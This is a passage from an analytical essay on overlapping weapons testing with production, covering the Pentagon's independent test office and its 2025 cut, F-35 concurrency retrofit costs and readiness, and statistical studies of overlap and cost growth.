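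Packard himself later complained about delay. He chaired the presidential Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, whose report on weapons buying was *A Formula for Action* (1986). The report called the 10 to 15 years needed for a major weapon a central problem because it raised costs and left the services with obsolete technology. Commercial projects of similar complexity, such as the Boeing 767, had taken about half as long.

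The commission cited Polaris and Minuteman as evidence that the Pentagon could match those commercial schedules. It also recommended testing prototypes of unproven technology under simulated operational conditions before authorizing production, but the Pentagon had approved Minuteman production almost a year before the missile's first flight. The missiles deserved the commission's praise for speed, but they would have been much less attractive examples if it had judged them by their operational tests or their warheads.

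### DIVAD and the independent test director

The Army's Sergeant York gun, usually called DIVAD, was supposed to protect tanks from aircraft. In 1980 two contractors' prototypes went through the kind of competition Packard favored. Such a competition shows which of two weapons is better, but both may be inadequate. The Army picked a winner and began buying it before it had passed realistic operational tests. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled DIVAD in August 1985, after further tests and about $1.8 billion in spending.

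DIVAD's earlier test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam were among the scandals that had already led Congress to create an independent test office in 1983, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Senate voted for it 91 to 5. The president appoints the director of operational test and evaluation, subject to Senate approval. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress instead of to the officials who buy weapons, which removed the conflict of interest in Packard's arrangement.

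Federal law now generally bars a major program from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing and the director has reported on the results. But there are several ways to build or field a weapon sooner:

| Route | What it allows | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rate production | Building weapons for tests and to get the factory started | The Pentagon must explain to Congress any quantity above 10% of the planned total |
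| Early fielding | Sending some of those weapons to military units | The director must report on the testing so far |
| Live-fire waiver | Skipping tests that fire real munitions at a complete weapon | The secretary must certify that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Middle-tier program | Using a faster process that bypasses many of the usual steps | No explicit requirement for the director to oversee it |

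The 10% figure triggers an explanation and is not a cap, so low-rate production can grow very large, as it did with the F-35.

Under these rules, the Air Force could still have put three Atlas missiles on alert in October 1959, provided that the director reported on the tests. Activating one squadron after another would have been much harder, since ten percent of the planned force of 132 missiles is about 13. The rules would have preserved most of the deterrent value of deploying early while limiting the number of missiles that needed a retrofit.

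Hutchison, a Pentagon official who worked on developmental testing and acknowledged a bias, thought the emphasis on operational testing had gone too far. In 1999 the Pentagon abolished the office that oversaw developmental tests, and Congress reversed this ten years later. Hutchison argued that a program succeeds by getting the design right before production starts. The Atlas gyro failures support part of that argument, since development flights had exposed the problem before SAC lost two missiles to it.

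### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could request some of it back after 60 days.

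Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require and that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The cut was supposed to save more than $300 million a year. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the cut.

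GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, reports that the office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. (Warren and Norcross put the number before the cut at 126.) The audit also reports that the number of weapons on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

On those figures, the office went from about three programs per civilian post to almost six, then back to about four as it regained posts. If it had kept all 265 programs, it would still have had almost six per post. These averages also don't account for the loss of specialists. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programs in fields they did not know well, and for about two months they had trouble accessing test data because the contract for managing it had stopped.

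The same staff said the cuts increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They know the work, but they have an interest in a larger office. The main evidence is about capacity rather than a particular weapon that failed. Such a failure may take years to appear, as it did with the W47's safety devices.

Middle-tier programs are the more immediate concern. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. Staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Not every small project needs the director's attention, but the arrangement gives a service in a hurry a reason to pick the process with less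 testing.

### Speed as the organizing principle

In November 2025 Hegseth announced wider changes to how the Pentagon, by then also called the Department of War, buys weapons. Hastings (2026), in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, quotes the central line: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle." The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for a "mandate to accept more risk". It also promises more investment in test ranges and equipment, fewer "bureaucratic test managers", and more people who test weapons.

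Programs gain nothing from waiting months for a range, so more testers and better ranges could speed up development without increasing overlap. But testers can't do the overseers' job, because even after a well-run trial, a service's leaders can start production in spite of the results. The 1970 staff study recommended independent testers on the grounds that developers should not judge their own weapons.

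A draft of the Pentagon's November memo attributed delay mainly to inflexible and unaccountable management, poor incentives for industry and too little use of private investment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. The draft did not list testing among the main causes, though it did ask for more adaptable testing. RAND had also found in 1979 that the longest delays occurred outside the development phase.

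Hegseth described the policy as a trade: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." An essay from the think tank CFR agreed that falling behind had become the greater danger, but warned that the reforms would fail if they undermined testing. The trade can make sense for a weapon that troops use often, because faults soon appear and the factory can correct them, but it makes less sense for one that sits unused, since its faults may stay hidden until a war. For the crew of a Polaris submarine carrying W47 warheads, for example, the risk accepted during development was an operational risk.

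The Pentagon has begun to use faster buying methods for nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* cites a nuclear-capable cruise missile launched from ships or submarines. Such a missile has no routine combat use that could reveal its faults, so its reliability depends more on testing and inspection.

In December 2025 GAO proposed a different way to save time. Its 13 recommendations included bringing testers in when a program plans how to buy a weapon and testing in repeated rounds instead of mostly at the end. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

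Congress has asked for both oversight and speed. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the test director's office to carry out its legal duties. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology.

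On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued that the removal appeared to break laws requiring public, unclassified reports. It also found that the files were still on the website on 17 August, which makes the security explanation hard to believe. POGO has since posted copies.

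Removing the links made it harder for outsiders to compare what testers found with what the services later bought. It did little to hide old faults from foreign governments, because the reports had already been public for years. For the missiles of the 1960s, much of the evidence for such a comparison became available only decades later.

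## Audits: the F-35 and the cost of building before testing

The F-35 fighter was developed under the reformed rules, which included an independent test office and a law against full production before operational testing. It still had one of the largest overlaps between testing and production of any military program. GAO has reviewed the program every year since 2001, so the public record of what the overlap cost is much fuller than for Atlas or Minuteman.

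Lockheed Martin won the contract in October 2001 to develop three versions of the F-35: the A for Air Force runways; the B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps; and the C for Navy aircraft carriers.

### A bet on simulation

FlightGlobal describes the F-35 as the first combat aircraft begun after a revolution in digital design. Pentagon planners expected the new software to catch most faults before any aircraft flew. Few faults would mean few retrofits, so they saw little reason to delay production for flight tests. Lockheed's workers would go straight from building test aircraft to building production ones, and output would rise steeply every year.

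The Pentagon bought its first two production F-35s in fiscal year 2007. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (Gertler 2012), a study for Congress, dates the first flight of an initial F-35A to December 2006, the F-35B to June 2008, an improved F-35A to November 2009 and the F-35C to June 2010. By the time the improved F-35A flew, the Pentagon had funded 28 aircraft, 15 of them F-35As.

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) sets the purchases beside the progress of flight testing:

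| Fiscal year | American aircraft bought so far | Development flight tests complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | under 1% |
| 2009 | 28 | under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 1% |
| 2011 | 90 | 5% |
| 2012 | 121 | 17% |
| 2013 | 150 | 32% |
| 2014 | 179 | 52% |
| 2015 | 223 | 72% |
| 2016 | 289 | 91% |
| 2017 | 365 | 100% |

The percentages are for the start of each fiscal year, and those from 2013 onward are planned figures. The table somewhat understates how much engineers knew when building began, because production started later than the budget year that funded it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, put flight testing at about 34% complete in November 2012, when the program was just starting its fifth production lot, funded in the 2011 budget.

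GAO had objected in advance, urging the Pentagon in 2007 to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year for three years, until each version had demonstrated its basic flying qualities. The Pentagon bought 56 over the next three fiscal years, fewer than the 72 this limit would have allowed. The larger problem in those years was that the test flights weren't happening, and a cap on production gives little protection if testing also slips.

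### The 2011 review

In November 2010 a bulkhead in an F-35B cracked after 1,500 hours of durability testing on the ground, though the airframe is supposed to last 8,000 hours. Lockheed acknowledged a design error, and engineers looking for similar weaknesses found places likely to crack early in all three versions.

A year later, five Pentagon acquisition officials reviewed the program's concurrency. They spent about two weeks going through existing assessments and finished their report on 29 November 2011. It soon leaked. *F35* (2012), an analysis on a defense blog, lists the 13 problems they found:

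| The panel's judgment | Problems |
|---|---|
| Major consequences, not yet solved | Helmet display, fuel dumping, combined power and cooling unit, tailhook, one classified problem |
| Possibly major, not yet understood | Shaking in flight, fatigue life of the airframe, slow flight testing |
| Moderate | Software, weight, heat, the maintenance computer system, lightning protection |

The carrier version of the F-35 had a tailhook problem that was possibly very hard to fix. A carrier aircraft lands by catching a wire with its hook. The F-35's hook hung close behind the main wheels, which pressed the wire flat, and the wire may not have had time to spring back up before the hook passed over it. Reshaping the hook might be enough, but if it wasn't, engineers would have to move the hook, and there were few places on the airframe to put it. The Pentagon had started buying the carrier version in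 fiscal year 2010.

The panel did not recommend stopping production over any of the 13 problems. It was more concerned that the program was still finding faults at "a rate more typical of early design experience", a phrase that Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?* quotes from the report. The case for the overlap had depended entirely on the design being more mature than that. The panel advised freezing American orders at 30 a year until Lockheed showed that the design had matured. The Pentagon largely followed this advice, planning 29 to 31 aircraft a year from fiscal year 2012 through 2014.

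In Breaking Defense's *JSF’s Build And Test Was ‘Miscalculation,’ Adm. Venlet Says; Production Must Slow*, Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the program, said squadrons were receiving new jets and having to return them within a year for a couple of months of structural work at a depot. He also said that cracks of this kind were normal and that the F-35 had turned out "more like standard fighters". If he was right, the cracks would have appeared on any schedule, but overlapping production with testing meant that dozens of production aircraft were built with the same flaws.

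In February 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, told a Washington audience that putting the F-35 into production years before its first test flight was "acquisition malpractice". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his reasoning was that officials had optimistically predicted that their design tools and simulations were good enough that they didn't need to worry about what testing would find, and they were wrong. Kendall called the F-35 an extreme case but wanted production to continue at a reasonable rate.

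Kendall's "years" is imprecise, since an early F-35A flew within months of the first purchase, though the word fits the improved F-35A better. His criticism holds whichever first flight is used, because the Pentagon had bought 28 aircraft with less than 1% of the flight tests done.

### How officials count the bill

Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report what concurrency was costing. The estimate covers known fixes, fixes that further testing will probably require, and the number of aircraft that need each one. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a known wing repair costs $500,000 and 60 aircraft need it, which adds $30 million. A second problem has a 40% chance of turning up and would require a $400,000 repair on 150 aircraft, so it adds 0.4 × 150 × $400,000 = $24 million. The total is $54 million. If the contract makes the manufacturer pay half, the government's bill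 drops to $27 million, but the aircraft still need the same amount of work.

At the end of 2011, nobody outside the program knew even roughly how much it would cost to fix the F-35s built before testing was complete. FlightGlobal estimated between $440 million and $5.4 billion. It based the low figure on Lockheed's view that the hardware would stop changing after the fifth production lot, so that 88 aircraft would need fixes at $5 million each. For the high figure, it assumed 543 aircraft would need fixes at $10 million each.

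The official estimates fell inside that range:

| Date of estimate | Projected cost to the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | $2.57 billion |
| May 2013 | $1.75 billion |
| Early 2014 | $1.65 billion |
| March 2015 | $1.69 billion |
| 2016 | $1.76 billion |
| March 2017 | $1.44 billion |
| March 2018 | $1.41 billion |

Drew reported for FlightGlobal that the 2015 figure consisted of $1.19 billion for known problems and $500 million for predicted ones. By 2018, with development testing over, predicted problems accounted for only about $30 million. The 2016 figure comes from Inside Defense, and the last two come from a later Inside Defense report.

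Most of the fall came in the first eight months, which is suspiciously fast for engineering progress. A better explanation is that the first estimate was too high. *Lockheed F-35 upgrades to cost $920 million less, U.S. projects* (Capaccio, 2014) reports that the Pentagon had based its earlier figures more on computer models using historical data, and later replaced much of this with the actual costs of approved changes. Officials also expected fewer faults and were getting fixes into production faster. Lockheed's agreement to pay half the retrofit cost on later lots could explain part of the fall, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sees Decline In F-35 Redevelopment Costs* puts $500 million of the early drop in the first five lots, and the government was paying for all the retrofits in the first four.

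Capaccio's figures for individual lots are more revealing than the total. The last column divides each estimate by the size of the lot:

| Lot | Aircraft | Estimated retrofit cost in 2014 | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | $270 million | $8.4 million |
| 6 | 36 | $190 million | $5.3 million |
| 7 | 35 | $140 million | $4.0 million |
| 8 | 43 | $100 million | $2.3 million |

The more testing engineers had finished before Lockheed built an aircraft, the less the Pentagon expected to spend on repairing it. Cost sharing cannot explain the fall from lot 6 to lot 8, since Lockheed was due to pay half on all three lots. Some of these aircraft were for foreign buyers, and the estimate may leave those buyers out, so the true decline could be a little less steep. The figure for lot 8 also relied more on prediction, because Lockheed had not built those aircraft yet. Even so, this is about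 the closest the F-35 record comes to showing how different amounts of overlap between testing and production affected repair costs.

The same figures are evidence against Lockheed's forecast that only the first 88 aircraft would need the full set of changes, because changes to Lots 6 to 8 alone were expected to cost the government $430 million.

### What the estimate leaves out

The official figure covers only the Pentagon's share of the cost of fixing American aircraft. It excludes what Lockheed pays, the cost of fixing allies' jets, and the one-time engineering cost of designing each fix.

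It also leaves out the cost of lost flying time. All 63 aircraft in the first four lots needed a wing-root rib repaired before they reached 574 flying hours for the F-35A or 750 for the F-35B. If each spent two months at a depot, the services lost more than ten years of aircraft time. GAO found that the overlap also slowed deliveries, pilot and mechanic training, and the setting up of bases.

Reliability suffered too. The program had planned for the F-35B to fly 2.2 hours between failures by October 2011, but it averaged about 0.5. The F-35A averaged 2.6 hours against a planned 3.7, while the F-35C, which had flown much less, was slightly ahead of its plan. Program officials told GAO that the shortfall was mainly due to their not installing and testing known fixes quickly enough. This is unusually direct evidence that the overlap lowered reliability, at least for a time, because it comes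 from the people running the program, who had no obvious reason to blame their own schedule.

Fixes that are never made also add nothing to the cost of concurrency. In October 2017 POGO reported that the Air Force might leave 108 early F-35As without the upgrades they needed for combat. Grazier seems to imply in *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report* that each aircraft still needed more than 200 modifications, though the text could also mean 200 different modifications across the group. The program office answered that it knew of no such option under consideration, though it had given the services data on the idea, and that its own analysis favored upgrading the jets. The episode shows how a service short of money could make concurrency look cheaper by accepting worse aircraft, but it doesn't show that the Air Force abandoned any upgrades.

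### The case for keeping the line running

Lockheed argued in 2011 that slowing production would also cost money, because workers become less efficient when output stalls, each aircraft carries more of the factory's fixed costs, and the services have to keep old fighters flying longer. Program officials later said the problem was temporary. Their spokesman said in 2015 that much of the discovery had already happened, and Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, Venlet's successor, expected to be out of the "rut" by 2017 or 2018.

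Lockheed has a good case if the retrofit bill is the only cost counted. The Pentagon planned to spend $69 billion on aircraft through fiscal year 2017. The $1.41 billion retrofit bill is about 2% of that, or 4% if doubled to allow for Lockheed's share. A long pause would have cost more than the retrofits if it had raised the price of every aircraft by more than 4%.

But the bill stayed small partly because the Pentagon slowed its purchases. In 2002 it planned to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017, and by 2012 it had cut that to 365. At the original pace, more than four times as many jets might have needed the same repairs. The falling estimate is therefore partly a success for the critics of concurrency, who had asked for slower purchases.

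The argument about old fighters also looks weaker in hindsight, since early production did not spare the Air Force the expense of keeping them in service. In 2011 the Air Force announced that it would extend the lives of more than 300 F-16s because the F-35 was late.

Early aircraft gave pilots and mechanics something to train on, a benefit not included in the cost figures, but this benefit also came late. The software for initial training reached flight testing three years behind the 2006 plan, and DOT&E reported in 2011 that immature aircraft were delaying flight training.

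### Operational testing ends in 2024

Bogdan's forecast was about right for development, which the program completed in 2018. Operational testing took much longer. In 2019 the program extended the schedule by nine months, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020). The remaining tests then had to wait for a simulator, although the program had relied on simulation to justify early production. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) found the simulator still unfinished while factories were building more than 125 aircraft a year for the United States and its allies.

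DOT&E issued its report in February 2024, and on 12 March the Pentagon approved full-rate production, which it had originally planned to do in 2012. The program had already delivered more than 900 aircraft by May 2023, so the approval changed production little. The F-35 scores 100 on Glass's concurrency scale if production began with the first low-rate lot, which describes what happened far better than the score of 0 it gets if production began with the 2024 approval.

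*F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes a heavily redacted copy of the test report that POGO obtained. The Pentagon wanted 70% of the aircraft to be able to fly at least one kind of mission, but the best version reached only 62% in the tests, even with extensive help from contractors. Crews had trouble getting four jets of the same version into the air together. Every F-35A flew its test missions with a substandard stealth coating or structure. The gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation. These findings come from the test office, though POGO itself campaigns against buying weapons before testing is complete.

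The gun is the clearest example of how early production multiplies a fault. Only the F-35A has a built-in gun, and the Air Force already had hundreds of F-35As. News stories in March 2024 described the gun as effective. POGO doubted that anyone could have repaired and tested so many guns in a month, and suggested that new software had improved the aiming but not the gun itself.

### Why only one F-35 in four is fully ready

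Two years after the full-rate decision, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reported that American F-35s could perform all their missions only 25% of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 38% in 2021. They could perform at least one mission 44% of the time, down from 67%. Both rates count only aircraft in their units' possession, so jets at a depot for retrofits probably do not lower them.

It would be easy to blame all of this on concurrency, but the causes that officials gave GAO differ a great deal in how closely they are tied to it:

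| Cause | Connection with building before testing |
|---|---|
| Several configurations in service, each with its own parts and procedures | Strong |
| New jets delivered with unfinished software | Strong, but the overlap is in a later upgrade |
| Too few spare parts and slow depot repairs | Indirect: the services put money into aircraft before support |
| Corrosion, with too little staff and equipment to deal with it | Weak |
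| Inspections done one after another instead of together | None apparent |

Atlas crews had faced the first of these, since they had to maintain three models with different launch equipment. The shortage of spare parts is harder to attribute to concurrency. The program office admitted to GAO that it and the services had underinvested in support early on because they gave priority to buying aircraft. A sequential program could have made the same mistake, but fewer aircraft would have been waiting for parts when the problem was discovered.

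The unfinished software is part of an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, and Air Force officials gave it as one reason for the drop in 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, the F-35A was fully capable 54% of the time in 2021, 36.2% in 2024 and 28.5% in 2025. New jets that were never fully capable could explain the whole drop from 2024 to 2025 only if they made up about 21% of the fleet (1 − 28.5/36.2), or more than 100 of the Air Force's roughly 500 F-35As. That seems a lot for one year, and the officials also blamed scarce parts and corrosion. About 70% of the decline since 2021 had already happened by 2024.

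Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, told the magazine that F-35s had performed very well in recent combat because they had the parts and experienced mechanics they needed. This suggests that the basic design works and that support is now the main constraint. But the Air Force had given those jets priority, and Birkey acknowledged that this strains the rest of the fleet.

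The program office wants the aircraft to be fully capable 65% of the time by 2030, and estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal year 2031. That is almost ten times the last official estimate for concurrency. If a tenth of it results from buying aircraft too early, the true cost of concurrency is about twice the official estimate. The office divides the money among spare parts, depots and maintenance, so its breakdown doesn't show how much is due to early purchases.

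## Statistics and surveys: does overlap predict higher costs?

The F-35 audits show what overlap cost one program. Analysts who have compared many programs to see whether overlap usually raises costs have found a weak link or none.

### What the comparisons found

For the Congressional Budget Office, Glass compared 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the field, including missiles, helicopters and the M1 tank. Glass scored each on the scale described earlier, which is the share of operational test time remaining when the Pentagon approved production. The costs below exclude changes due to inflation or the number ordered. Delay is a percentage of the time originally planned between the start of full-scale development and initial operational capability.

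| Concurrency | Programs | Average unit cost, as % of first estimate | Lowest and highest | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (66 or more) | 4 | 288 | 141–527 | 49% |
| Medium (33 to 66) | 5 | 233 | 118–389 | 71% |
| Low (under 33) | 5 | 193 | 133–300 | 59% |

The averages rise with concurrency, but the high group has the highest average only because of one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its estimate. Without Copperhead, the group's average falls to 208, below the medium group's.

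The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Concurrency therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth (0.38 squared). Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay, but the study's own data give −0.12, meaning that more concurrent programs tended to have very slightly shorter delays.

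Although the correlation across Glass's 14 programs is weak, the best-fit line rises from a unit cost of 170% of the estimate with no concurrency to 315% with complete concurrency, which would be a very large effect if overlap caused it. The correlation is weak because programs with similar concurrency scores had very different costs, and with so few programs the line could easily be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of going from no overlap to complete overlap runs from a saving of 76 percentage points to an increase of 367.

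Glass also describes a larger comparison by the Defense Science Board, which reviewed 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board did not publish detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not check the result. According to Foote, the board also found no link between concurrency and lower quality. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to a finding about reliability, but it also lacks detailed published data.

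In *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (1993), Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues used a RAND database of 197 major programs. They concentrated on about 128 that were at least three years into full-scale development, because costs keep growing as programs age. These had overrun by 20% on average, much as Dews and colleagues had found for the 1970s. They measured concurrency as the number of months between approval of low-rate production and the end of initial operational testing, and found no strong link between concurrency and higher or lower cost growth. Among programs with some overlap, those with more seemed to have lower cost growth.

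They urged caution about this result. When they examined a few programs in detail, they found that some of the official dates, especially for the end of testing, were wrong. Such errors tend to hide a real relationship.

Drezner and colleagues found that longer programs had higher cost growth. Technical trouble could cause both, as it could with the delays and overruns that Peck and Scherer linked, so the finding doesn't show that shortening programs through overlap would reduce cost growth.

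The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy, measured overlap as the share of development spending that fell in years when the Pentagon was also paying for production. It too found no strong link between overlap and cost growth.

### Different measures rank programs differently

These studies cannot simply be added together, because a program can look highly concurrent on one measure and cautious on another. Consider two invented programs, each with a planned force of 200 missiles and a development budget of $1 billion:

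| | Program A | Program B | More concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of operational testing | 12 months | 40 months | |
| Months of testing left when production is approved | 6 | 10 | B |
| Share of test time left | 6/12 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% | A |
| Missiles bought before testing ends | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) | B |
| Development money spent during production | $400 million (40%) | $200 million (20%) | A |

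Program A spends heavily on development during production because its engineers are working on a later model. This work raises its score on the spending measure but puts no untested missiles in the field. Program B does most of its testing first but then builds quickly. If the last month of testing exposes a fault in every missile, A has 10 missiles to repair and B has 60. The number of units bought is therefore the most useful of these measures for predicting retrofits, and it fits the economic model of retrofit costs, which the others do not.

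Glass rejected measures based on total development time or money because a long or interrupted program makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Glass would have preferred to count the tests remaining, but the records were incomplete, so the study counted time instead. A month of routine flights therefore counts as much as a month that includes the hardest test.

The measured overlap between testing and production depends on which tests an analyst counts, as the Air Force's new T-7 training jet shows. The service decided to start production in April 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, and tests of lower-priority requirements will run until May 2029. The overlap is 24 months by the first date and 37 months by the second.

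The Defense Science Board's *Concurrency and Risk of the F-22 Program* avoids the problem by listing, for each area of risk in the fighter program, specific events that should take place before the Air Force awards a contract for 12 aircraft. Events are harder to turn into a statistic, but they show what engineers have learned by the time they commit to production, which is what matters for reliability.

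### What program managers thought in 1986

For the 1986 thesis, Foote interviewed 20 managers at the Aeronautical Systems Division, the Air Force organization that bought aircraft and many of their weapons. Fifteen supported concurrency, provided that a threat to national security required it. Five disliked it and preferred to finish one stage before starting the next.

A staff officer recommended the 20 respondents, so they were not a random sample. All had worked on concurrent programs, and many were therefore judging their own work. Senior managers were more likely to mention long-term savings, while those dealing with retrofits talked about the cost of rework.

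Most said they had not really chosen to overlap. Their superiors set a date for initial operational capability, and the schedule followed from it. Some overlap was unplanned. When development slipped but the date stayed fixed, managers overlapped the remaining work. Glass's score could miss some of this unplanned overlap because it relies on the testing planned when production was approved and would not rise if the tests later ran late.

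A few managers mentioned reliability directly. One said, "I think what suffers when you're concurrent is your reliability." Another said that equipment already in the field was somewhat less reliable than it should have been, and that the program was spending heavily to improve it. Several managers complained that early budget cuts reduced the number of aircraft or missiles available for testing. If that was common, concurrent programs may have done less testing, in addition to doing it later.

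Foote asked the managers what the using commands, which operated the weapons, thought of concurrency, but did not interview the commands themselves. The managers usually answered that users welcomed early delivery and then complained about what they received. One said that "the user hates concurrency", though another thought the users of one quickly fielded aircraft were happy with it. These accounts are secondhand, and they come from managers whom the users may have been blaming. Foote expected the Air Force's logistics staff, who had to support the weapons, to see concurrency differently too, and recommended a separate study of their views.

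### Why a weak correlation does not clear concurrency

Every manager who discussed how to make concurrency less risky said the key was a design with little new technology. One called it "just dumb" to use concurrency in a program that still needed an invention. If the services follow this advice, simply comparing the overruns of concurrent programs with those of other programs can be misleading. Suppose easy designs overrun by 10% and hard ones by 40%, and concurrency adds 15 percentage points to either. If managers use concurrency only for easy designs, the concurrent programs will overrun by 25% and the others by 40%, so concurrency will appear to save money even though it raises the cost of every program that uses it.

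The bias could also make concurrent programs look worse than they should, if leaders impose early dates on their most ambitious projects. The managers' accounts suggest that both kinds of bias occurred, so the direction of the error is unclear.

RAND's figures on prototypes show how misleading such comparisons can be. Programs that built prototypes overran by 26%, while those without prototypes overran by 16%. This gap need not mean that prototypes cause overruns. Drezner and colleagues suggested that the services may have built prototypes mainly for the riskier designs, and that a prototype can reveal costs the original estimate missed.

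In 2020 GAO reported a result much more favorable to early testing. Programs that tested a complete prototype by the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, fell behind schedule by 13%, compared with 43% for the rest. But a program already in difficulty may not have a prototype ready by then, so the delay could explain the missing test. GAO's earlier analysis, which it called exploratory, was also small, covering 15 programs in 2018 and 17 in 2019.

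Recent results for the Pentagon's faster middle-tier programs are hard to interpret for similar reasons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that even these programs faced delays in developing and fielding technology. The 2026 assessment reported that their combined cost had risen, mainly because more of the largest and most time-consuming programs had started using the process. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether a faster process makes a given weapon more expensive.

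Cancellation removes some of the worst cases from the data. Glass included only weapons that reached the field, so the study left out the DIVAD gun, which was canceled after the Army had bought 146. If concurrent programs are more likely to fail completely, a study of only fielded weapons will make concurrency look safer than it is.

Gaps in the records can have the same effect. Williamson began with 244 programs but had complete data for only 67, largely because schedule dates were missing. Average cost growth was 29% among all programs with cost data and 21% among the 67. The worst overrun was 1,071% in the larger group and 195% among the 67. Williamson also criticized RAND for comparing only one or two factors at a time, since a third factor can hide a real relationship or create a false one. However, Williamson had no objective measure of technical risk, the factor that matters most here.

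Except for RAND's, the samples are too small to detect anything but a strong relationship. If the true correlation were 0.38, as in Glass's data, a researcher would need about 50 programs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. RAND had enough programs, but its dates were unreliable.

Even a perfect study of cost growth would not settle the question about the early missiles. Cost growth measures how far a program exceeds its estimate, so a program that budgets $500 million for retrofits and spends that amount shows no growth. Cost growth also leaves out faults that a service never repairs. In Glass's data, it includes engineering improvements as well as repairs, because the Pentagon's reports did not separate them. Drezner and colleagues compared cost growth with performance and found no relationship, but they thought their performance score was too crude to show one.

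### Why famous failures do not convict it

Critics of concurrency can cite DIVAD, Copperhead and the F-35, while defenders can cite Pershing I, an Army missile of the 1960s. The Pentagon approved its production more than two years before field testing began, and Glass reports that it met its most important goals without significant cost increases or delays. Either side could find evidence in Glass's 14 programs. The Patriot missile scored 83 for concurrency and cost 256% of its estimate, while the Stinger missile scored only 25 and cost 300%.

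A list of failures also doesn't show how often overlapping programs fail. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's costliest programs since 1990 have wasted billions of dollars, often without delivering a usable weapon. To blame overlap for such failures, an analyst would have to know how many concurrent programs succeeded and how many sequential ones failed.

A program's reputation can change quickly, too. In 1986 Foote called the B-1B bomber a very successful concurrent program. Two years later, Glass cited the bomber's troubled defensive electronics as an example of what had worried Congress about concurrency. Foote also argued that DIVAD's trouble was its basic concept, which relied on a particular gun and radar against increasingly capable Soviet helicopters, and questioned whether any amount of time could have perfected it.

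### What would measure reliability directly

The comparisons support only the conclusion that the amount of overlap between testing and production is a poor predictor of how far a program will exceed its budget. Overlap could still have a large average effect on cost. Apart from the Defense Science Board's unpublished evidence on quality, the comparisons barely address whether the weapons worked.

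A direct study would record how often weapons failed at set ages, such as one, three and five years after delivery. For missiles, it would use the result of every attempted launch, along with warhead inspections. For aircraft, it would use flying hours between failures. Each record would include the production lot and any earlier retrofits, so that repaired weapons could be distinguished from those that were sound when they left the factory. For each fault, the study would also need the date of discovery, the number of units already built, and a judgment of whether a longer test program would have found it. Someone would have to rate the technical difficulty of each design before production, while the outcome was still unknown. The study would also have to keep canceled programs in the sample.

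The most useful comparison would be between production lots of the same weapon built before and after testing ended. The basic design and the contractor would be the same, although the factory would have more experience by the time it built the later lots.

Such a study would be difficult for missiles. Testers would need about 350 launches from each group of lots to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reliability from 60% to 70%. The Air Force planned only 75 operational test launches for both models of Minuteman I together. Aircraft would be much easier to study, because they fly repeatedly and a squadron can record hundreds of failures without losing an aircraft.

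## Software updates: can faults be repaired after fielding?

The more missiles, warheads or airframes a factory had built, the more a retrofit cost, because workers had to open each one. A software correction costs almost the same for ten aircraft as for ten thousand. If most faults in a modern weapon are in its software, the main expense of starting production early should shrink, and a service could field the weapon first and repair it in use.

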